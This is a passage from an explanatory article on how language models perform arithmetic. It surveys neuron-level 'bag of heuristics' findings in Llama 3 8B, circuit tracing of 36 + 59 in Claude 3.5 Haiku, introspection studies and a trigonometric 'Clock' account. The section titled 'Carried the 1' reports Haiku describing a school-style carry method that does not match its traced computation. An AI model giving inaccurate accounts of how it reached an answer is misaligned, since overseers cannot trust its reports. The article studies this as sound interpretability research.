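The researchers then checked the circuit by fixing every component outside it at its average activity over all the arithmetic problems. As a measure of performance they used NL, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL is 1 when the correct answer comes out on top. The circuit's faithfulness is

F(circuit) = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)),

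where NL(nothing) is the score when every component has its average activity, so that the model has no information about the particular problem. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than this, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The average over the four operations was 0.96.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 96% may solve fewer than 96% of the problems. Suppose that NL(nothing) is 0.40, and that with only the circuit intact, the correct answer has a logit of 24.4 and a wrong answer has 25. NL(circuit) is then 0.976, and the faithfulness is 0.576 / 0.60 = 0.96, although the model would give the wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers disable the other components can greatly alter such scores.

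The circuit with this score still contained every MLP in the model. The researchers had so far shown that arithmetic needs few attention heads: six for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

To cut the circuit down much further, Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in the later MLPs one at a time and ranked them by their average effect. They then kept only the top neurons in each of these layers and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation.

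The operations share many, but not all, of these neurons. For an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons listed for either operation were listed for both. The researchers therefore analysed each operation separately.

The researchers examined when each neuron fires and which numbers it makes the model more likely to output. To see when a neuron fires, they recorded its activation for each pair of numbers and drew the results as a map, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. To see which numbers it makes more likely, they converted its output vector directly into logits, as though nothing else in the network contributed. Many of the maps showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes, grids or bands, which the researchers used to define five types of heuristic.

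| Type | When the neuron fires | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number in the problem, or the answer, lies within an interval | An addition neuron for answers from 240 to 270, which favours 254, 255 and 253 most |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | A subtraction neuron for answers divisible by 8, which favours 192, 384 and 288 |
| Pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron for answers with 6 as the tens digit, which favours 164, 163 and 464 |
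| Identical operands | The two numbers are the same | A subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A division neuron for the answers 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

The identical-operands neuron for subtraction follows a rule that completely determines the answer to the problems it covers, since any number minus itself is 0. A child could use the same rule as a strategy. Most of the other neurons favour many numbers at once, so each supplies only part of an answer.

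### Direct and indirect heuristics

A direct heuristic fires for a certain combination of the two numbers and promotes answers that fit it, as the neuron for answers divisible by 8 does. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the numbers, and its output often serves as input to later neurons instead of promoting an answer. In layer 16, for instance, one subtraction neuron fires when the second number ends in 8. That digit alone gives no information about the answer, and the numbers the neuron promotes most (369, 271 and 761) have no obvious connection with it.

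One addition neuron in layer 17 fires when either number in the problem is 2 more than a multiple of 5. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most strongly end in 2. But when both numbers meet this condition, as in 7 + 12, their sum ends in 4 or 9. The neuron's output therefore reflects a property of the numbers in the problem, and would be a poor guide to the answer if the model used it directly.

Because some heuristics are indirect, the description of an "unordered" bag fits the final addition of scores better than the computation before it. Contributions to the logits can be added in any order, but a neuron in layer 24 can depend on what a neuron in layer 16 has already computed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small preliminary study of the same model, that the heuristic neurons may belong to larger circuits for single digits.

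### Matching neurons to types

Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to compare every important neuron with every heuristic. For "the answer is from 150 to 180" in subtraction, it works like this:

1. List all the problems that fit the heuristic. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 4,216.
2. Find the 4,216 problems on which the neuron is most active. For a direct heuristic, first multiply its activation on each problem by the logit its output vector gives the correct answer.
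3. Count how many problems are on both lists, and divide by 4,216.
4. If the result is at least 0.6, label the neuron with this heuristic.

A neuron can receive several labels. For example, the neuron for answers from 240 to 270 also has labels for answers from 250 to 300 and for answers with 5 as the tens digit. This is partly because the program tests only some ranges, so a neuron whose true range lies between two of them may match both.

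By this procedure, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation fitted at least one heuristic. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same labels and threshold to addition neurons that Llama 3 8B also uses for word problems and code. They found that the most common type of heuristic was a digit pattern in the answer.

### Working through 226 − 68

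When the model processes "226 − 68 =", one of the active neurons is number 12,439 in layer 24. It fires for subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It can do this even if the model has not yet worked out the exact answer, because a rough estimate is enough. The last digit can also be found without the exact answer, because subtracting a number ending in 8 from a larger number ending in 6 always gives an answer ending in 8.

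A neuron for 150 to 180 and a neuron for answers ending in 8 leave three candidates, 158, 168 and 178. Other neurons have to separate them. One could boost numbers with 5 as the tens digit, and another those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The contribution sizes below are invented.

| Number | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total added to logit |
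|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 155 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 168 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 178 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 258 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

The number 158 has the highest logit, although no single neuron distinguishes it from all the others. When logits are converted to probabilities, a lead of d makes one number e^d times as probable as another, so 158's lead of 0.5 over 155 makes it only about 1.6 times as probable. But many small contributions can add up to a confident answer. If ten neurons of each kind were active instead of one, the lead would be 5, and 158 would be about 148 times as probable as 155.

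A child who solves 226 − 68 by subtracting 70 and adding 2 first gets 156, then 158. The model's calculation, as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, need not include such an intermediate result.

### Switching off one heuristic at a time

A label based on when a neuron fires does not show that the model uses the neuron that way. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues set the activations of all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the heuristic ("associated" problems) and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly before the change. The table gives its accuracy after the change, averaged over heuristics.

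| Operation | Associated problems | Unassociated problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 points |

Accuracy fell more on problems associated with the heuristic than on unassociated ones, as the researchers had predicted. The effect is clear for addition and subtraction but much weaker for multiplication. The losses of 9 to 14 points on unassociated problems show that the labels don't capture everything the neurons do. Some of those losses probably come from neurons with more than one label, because removing such a neuron disables all its roles at once.

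The model still got most of the associated problems right. One reason is that a neuron often fails to fire on some of the problems that fit its label, so switching it off doesn't affect the model's answers to them. Another is that the remaining heuristics may be enough to produce the right answer. In the invented example, 158 still has the highest total without the neuron for the tens digit, although its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3.

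When researchers remove a heuristic from the model and its answer stays right, the neurons that keep it right may be ones that were already contributing to it. A child's backup strategy works differently. If an adult forbids a child to recall the answer to 3 + 5, she can start counting, which she would not otherwise have done.

### Switching off several heuristics for one problem

If a correct answer depends on several heuristics, removing neurons from all of them should do more damage than removing neurons from just one. In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues listed the heuristics that applied to each problem. For 226 − 68, the list would include an even first number, a second number ending in 8 and an answer from 150 to 180. They switched off the neurons that best matched the listed heuristics, up to a fixed number, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. For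 comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons, chosen at random from heuristics that did not apply.

Removing the neurons that applied to the problem lowered accuracy much more. This happened in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer left almost no correct answers, even in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

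The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers chose the applicable neurons that matched their heuristics best, but picked the others at random. Neurons that match a heuristic closely might have larger effects in general. For direct heuristics, the matching score also includes how much a neuron promotes the correct answer, so removing high-scoring neurons is expected to hurt performance. The more informative result is that the researchers could predict which neurons mattered for a problem from its numbers and its answer, without measuring what each neuron did on that problem.

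Both experiments support the view that the model combines heuristics to produce a single answer. They don't test whether a few neurons could produce the answer alone, but this is already unlikely given the numbers that most heuristics promote.

### Why the model gets some problems wrong

Llama 3 8B gets about one in six multiplications wrong, along with a few additions and subtractions. Too few heuristics may apply to the problems it fails. Or enough may apply, but their neurons stay inactive when they should fire, or add too little to the logit of the correct answer.

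Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that the model fails because too few heuristics apply. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed problems. For example, with invented figures, 40 neurons that add 0.05 each contribute 2.0, while 30 that add 0.08 each contribute 2.4. The number of heuristics that apply matters less than how well they work on a given problem.

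The difference was small, and the comparison leaves out how strongly the heuristics promoted the wrong answer the model gave. Explaining a particular mistake requires that information too, because the model errs when another number has a higher logit than the correct answer. If the correct answer has a total of 2.4 and another number has 2.5, the model still gives the wrong answer.

A simpler task shows how conflicting heuristics can lead to errors. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Comparing only the numbers favors 110 cm, while comparing only the units favors 1.2 m. When the two lengths were close, a weighted sum of number and unit cues accounted for 75% of the variance in how strongly Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, preferred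 one length to the other. The true difference in length accounted for only 2%. Sasaki and colleagues use "heuristic" for a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone, not for a single neuron.

A child who skips a number while counting on for 5 + 3 makes an error in one step, and the rest of the procedure carries it through to the answer. A bag of heuristics may instead give a wrong answer because the heuristics together add too little support for the correct one, without any single step being faulty.

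### What the method could miss

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking at maps of neurons' activity and naming the patterns they recognised. They acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. The 9% of important neurons without a label could implement heuristics that nobody thought to look for, and a labelled neuron could do something more complicated than its label suggests.

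The threshold of 0.6 is also a matter of judgement. With no independent record of what each neuron does, the researchers estimated by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds produced. The same threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. Only 9% of the subtraction problems have answers from 150 to 180, so a neuron unrelated to this range would score about 0.09. But half of the problems have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5, and a modest preference for even numbers would be enough to reach 0.6. The 91% figure may therefore include neurons that fit their labels only loosely, along with some that fit closely.

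How Llama 3 8B tokenizes numbers may also matter. Because 226 is one token, the model never receives its digits separately, and it must produce all three digits of 158 at once. The written methods children learn at school work on one digit at a time, carrying or borrowing between columns. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. Such a model would have a forward pass for each digit of the answer.

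Using only correctly solved problems to find the circuit makes it easier to see how the model succeeds, but it can hide what happens when the model fails. A component that interferes with the right answer on difficult multiplications might never appear in the circuit. Ranking neurons by their average effect can also miss a neuron that is essential for only a handful of problems. Such neurons may well exist, since Li and Subramani found that the most important neurons vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

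These limits cast more doubt on how fully the heuristics describe the model than on whether the model has them. The ablations are good evidence that many neurons with different, partial selectivity contribute to the same answer, but weaker evidence that no larger procedure organises those neurons.

### Othello and the wider idea

In mid-2024, students in a research training programme used the phrase in a post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, about a small transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences of random legal moves in Othello. In this game, players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board and capture lines of the opponent's pieces by enclosing them. The model receives only the names of the squares played, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Researchers can also read the position of the pieces from its internal vectors.

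To learn how the model works out that position, the students examined its neurons and found some with narrow rules that apply to only one part of the board. One neuron fires if a player has just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The students' best guess was that the model relies on many independent rules like this, though they could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. One reader objected that a circuit designed to add numbers in parallel would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks.

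In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later fitted a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each of the model's neurons. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The others probably take part in more spread-out computations or don't follow simple rules.

Heuristics can be more self-sufficient in Othello than in arithmetic. A move is legal if it encloses a line of the opponent's pieces in any direction, so a neuron that detects one such line is enough to establish that the move is legal. Nikankin and colleagues, who describe the Othello research as concurrent with their own, find it more surprising that models rely on heuristics for arithmetic, where no single heuristic is likely to work for every answer.

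The general idea is older than the phrase "bag of heuristics". *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on AI alignment, contrasts a trained model that itself searches for good actions with one that is "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics". It argues that heuristics are often the better solution when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, because most of the computation needed can happen in advance, during training. This would fit a model that has to answer 226 − 68 in a single forward pass.

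*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* speculates that human problem-solving probably also mixes heuristics with more abstract models of a situation, but that people cannot learn such enormous numbers of specific rules. Limits on working memory and processing speed may push people towards methods that apply more widely. The children in Siegler's studies reported five strategies for addition, and one of them, the min strategy, works for any two whole numbers. For addition alone, Llama 3 8B has about 2,900 important neurons that fit a named heuristic, and most of them are useful only for some sums.

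## Claude 3.5 Haiku: two parallel pathways for 36 + 59

The experiments on Llama 3 8B showed that many heuristics contribute to one answer, but showed little about how the heuristics feed into one another. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced such connections for a single sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released five months earlier. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the method and the sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined where else the model uses the same components. They also asked the model how it had added the numbers, and its explanation did not match what they had traced.

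### Features, attribution graphs and operand plots

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to follow. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate Haiku's MLPs. Training pushed this network to use few features at a time, about 235 per token on average. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 6".

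An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer on one prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activity of its source feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of the arrows leading into it, so researchers can work backwards from "95" to the features that contributed most. They then remove the minor features and group similar ones by hand.

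The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 to find out what its arithmetic features respond to. An operand plot shows one feature's activity at the "=" token for each pair of numbers, like the maps Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 appears as 200 evenly spaced points. The researchers also found mistakes in their earlier interpretations this way. For example, from ordinary text alone, they had concluded that a feature of this second kind responded to any sum ending in 5.

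### From 36 and 59 to 95

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", the model works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit side by side.

| Stage | Rough pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers together | One near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues divide the rough pathway into a low-precision and a medium-precision path. All of these paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

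The features in the middle row are called lookup features, because they work like entries in an addition table. The model needs them because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before a feature fires, its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

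Suppose the feature fires whenever its input is above zero, and it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature will therefore also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither sum is 5.

A feature can detect a particular pair of digits more easily. If a 6 at the end of one number and a 9 at the end of the other each contribute 1, and the feature subtracts 1.5, it fires only when both are present. A feature for sums ending in 5 can then take input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "Graph of Heuristics" because the heuristics build on one another in a definite order.

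### Why neither pathway is a strategy

The last digit alone, 5, leaves twenty possible sums of two numbers below 100, from 5 to 195. The rough pathway makes numbers around 92 more likely but doesn't single one out. Together, the two pathways identify 95, which is 3 away from 92, while the next closest candidate, 85, is 7 away. This method always works if the last digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5.

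The tens digits alone are not enough to tell whether 36 + 59 is 85 or 95, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can come to anything from 80 to 98. The method children learn at school uses the carried 1 to distinguish the two. Haiku's rough pathway can distinguish them without a carry because it responds to more than the tens digits.

Neither pathway is a strategy for finding an exact sum, because neither produces the answer alone. The rough pathway might count as a strategy if the task were only to estimate the sum. A child who adds 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and then combines 80 and 15 also handles parts of the problem separately, and psychologists count the whole procedure as one strategy. Haiku's two pathways are more like the parts of that procedure than like counting and recall, which a child can use in place of each other. But the child's last step uses the exact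 results of the first two, whereas Haiku combines the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

### Turning features against the answer

An attribution graph describes the imitation network, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself. They set the features in a group to the negative of their normal activity, a stronger change than switching them off.

| Features reversed | Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 |
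|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| A number ends in 6 | 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing the features for a final 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the rough pathway mostly intact, so the answer stayed in the nineties. Reversing the rough features for the two numbers suppressed the rest of the rough pathway and left the last-digit pathway mostly intact. The two pathways are therefore largely independent until they combine.

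The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. The 98 looks as though the model added 9 to 9, but then reversing the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

### The same lookup in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no explicit sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the next item was the year. The journal began around 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995, whose last two digits are the sum of 36 and 59. Five groups of features from plain arithmetic were active, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year ending in 0.

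This citation allowed a more precise test than reversing features. The researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, which should change the last digit from 5 to 8. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement period lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and one had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a business table, a column of costs rose by almost $9,000 a month, and the feature fired where $35,820 followed $26,880, presumably because 26 + 9 is 35. The evidence for these two tables is the feature's activity and the researchers' reading of the text, whereas they tested the citation example with an intervention.

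Llama 3.1 8B seems to reuse its arithmetic in a similar way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for adding months, weekdays or hours.

Haiku can also use a lookup feature's result in a later step of a calculation. When it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. This is closer to a child's decomposition than anything in the graph for 36 + 59, because one result becomes the input to the next step.

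### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The imitation network does not reproduce Haiku's MLPs exactly, so each graph contains "error" nodes for whatever the features missed. The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed, so they show what information moved to the "=" token but not why. By default they omit inactive features, even if the answer depends on those features being suppressed.

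The interventions are only a coarse check on these problems, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of features, tried several layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. Still, changing the two pathways altered Haiku's answers largely as expected from the graph, and the study of Llama 3 8B found similar heuristics by examining neurons directly. The evidence that Haiku has both pathways is therefore good, though the evidence that it uses nothing else is much weaker.

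### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked it to explain briefly how it had got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, including the lookup features and the features for the sum's approximate size.

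The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. It leaves out the rough estimate, which the interventions show is important. It is less certain that the model made up the carry, because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a carrying mechanism.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Haiku's explanation differs from its computation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, which usually describe the school method. It had to learn to produce the answer in a single forward pass without examples to imitate, and this kind of training doesn't require the explanation to match the computation.

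### Comparison with a child's report

Siegler could check children's reports of counting against their solution times. Timing cannot test Haiku's account of its method, because a forward pass has the same number of layers with or without a carry. The attribution graph provides a check instead, and in this case it did not match Haiku's account.

A model's account of how it reached an immediate answer is therefore poor evidence unless something else confirms it. Children's accounts can be unreliable too. Slow counting is easy to report because the child says or thinks each number in turn, but reports of fast processes are much less reliable, as the German second graders' unreported shortcut showed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites research by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people often gave plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. It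 is fairer to compare Haiku's account with an adult's account of a very fast answer than with a six-year-old's account of counting on her fingers.

Siegler also had many trials to compare, while the finding about Haiku comes from one conversation about one sum. A comparable test would collect explanations for hundreds of sums and check whether the active features differ when the explanations do. If Haiku described carrying every time, researchers could not tell from its explanations which internal method it had used, even on sums where the explanations happened to be correct.

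### Can models report on their own computation at all?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out conditions for a genuine self-report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must in some way represent that it is in that state before reporting it. If a model did carry the 1 but would have described carrying anyway, its report would be accurate but would fail the condition that it depend on the internal state.

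Lindsey tested this by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to a model's internal vectors and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some of its answers therefore depended on its internal state, but it failed much more often than it succeeded.

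Results from open-weight models conflict. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. The information was present in at least two of the models, because a simple classifier reading their internal activity detected the change with 96% and 75% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained for the task also reported such changes almost perfectly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. At first, its most likely answer was "no" whether or not there had been an injection. After the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, the model detected about 40% of injections with hardly any more false alarms. Size, prompting and the type of change could all contribute to the difference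 in results.

Even a model that reports correctly on its own processing may need little self-knowledge to do so. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained model was right 90% of the time. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence well above chance in the same network before any training, so the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to detect. Detecting such a trace is much simpler than describing how two pathways combine to give 95.

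*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models often need fine-tuning to explain their internal processes, and that a fine-tuned model explains itself better than other models explain it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture and is not a sign of introspection in the psychological sense, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model first has to translate them.

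Unlike an explanation given afterwards, steps that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because later tokens can depend on them. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied carries in both the internal activity and the written steps of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. A classifier could read the carries from the internal activity. But when Dalton tried to change a carry there, the best method produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases, so the model may not use the carry in the form the classifier detected. Written carries had a clearer effect in the final version of the model, where blocking access to statements about carries disturbed the later steps or the answer more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. If Haiku had written out the carry before answering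 95, its account might have described part of the actual calculation.

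## Are the heuristics parts of a single algorithm?

A neuron that fires for sums ending in 3 looks like a separate trick when researchers study it alone, but it could also be one part of an orderly calculation that runs through many neurons. A language model might then have one complete method for adding, like one of a child's strategies, rather than thousands of partial rules. Three groups of researchers have found signs of such a calculation, but they describe it differently, and none has traced the whole of it.

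### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

As a number increases, part of its vector moves steadily in one direction, as if along a ruler. Other parts repeat after every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

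h(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100).

C is a matrix of fitted weights that turns the nine values into a vector of the model's full size. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the circle's period is how far you count to go around it once. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Researchers call such repeating components Fourier features. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix.

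The helix could fit the number vectors well even if the model did not use it. To test whether the model uses it, they ran GPT-J on a sum such as 12 + 46, replaced the vector for 12 with the fitted vector for 27, and measured how much the logit of 73, the sum of 27 and 46, rose. They did the same with the real vector for 27 and with a version of it that kept only the nine directions in which the vectors for different numbers vary most. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

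| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Whole part of a ÷ 5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On the last three tasks, however, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the vectors must contain something useful for those tasks that the helix leaves out.

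### 27 + 46 on the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had already described in small networks. To add 27 and 46, the model adds the angles for the two numbers on each circle, like turning a clock hand by the angle for 27 and then by the angle for 46.

| Period | 27 | 46 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (180°) | 0 (0°) | 1 (180°) |
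| 5 | 2 (144°) | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) |
| 10 | 7 (252°) | 6 (216°) | 3 (108°) |
| 100 | 27 (97.2°) | 46 (165.6°) | 73 (262.8°) |

On the circle with period 10, the hand passes the starting point once and stops at 3. The model does not have to carry a 1 from this circle to the tens, because the circle with period 100 adds the full numbers, not just their tens digits.

The model then has to turn these positions into an answer. In a simplified version, the circle with period T gives each candidate n a score of cos(2π(n − 73)/T), which is 1 if n has the same position as 73 and −1 if it is on the opposite side. With equal weights for the four circles, the scores are:

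| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 74 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 78 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 83 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The largest circle hardly distinguishes 73 from 74, so the smaller ones have to. This may be why models use circles at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding with only a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors. The line fitted almost perfectly, but it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. (The circles in turn cannot distinguish 73 from 173, which has the same position on all four, so the line or a longer wave has to do that.)

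After 73, the strongest candidates are 83 and 63, which share its position on three of the four circles. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause. They suspect that the model goes wrong when it converts the positions into an answer.

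This conversion adds up scores from several sources, as a bag of heuristics does. The two accounts therefore describe the last step in the same way, but they differ on whether the model has already worked out the sum by then.

### The step nobody has isolated

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the positions of the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the position of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine values for the sum described the last token's vector better than 27 directions chosen to capture the most variation. The account also fits individual neurons fairly well. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the sums, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, performance fell to about three-quarters of its previous level.

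They could not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers. One possibility is the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which requires the model to multiply a value for the first number by a value for the second. They looked for this multiplication in the network but couldn't isolate it. The positions of the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that it probably uses a modified algorithm, and that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. Their case is therefore weakest for the model most like Llama 3 8B, which provided the main evidence for the bag of heuristics.

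### Two descriptions of the same neuron

Suppose that a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 3)/10). The input is 1 when the sum ends in 3, 0.81 when it ends in 2 or 4, and lower for every other digit. If the neuron subtracts 0.9 and fires only when the result is positive, it fires exactly when the sum ends in 3, as in 27 + 46. Nikankin and colleagues would call this neuron a pattern heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a readout of the circle with period 10, and both descriptions would be right about when it fires.

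The two descriptions differ in where the neuron's input comes from. Earlier layers may have computed the position of the sum once, and this neuron and hundreds of others may all use the result. Or the neuron may depend on separate detectors for pairs of last digits, such as 7 and 6, like the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to neurons cannot settle this, because they depend on which problems make a neuron most active. Suppose a neuron subtracts nothing and follows the wave, so that it also responds strongly to sums ending in 2 and 4. The problems that activate it most still have sums ending in 3, so it would match the label "ends in 3" perfectly. Either a sharp rule or a smooth wave would therefore produce a high match.

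### A separate circuit for each digit

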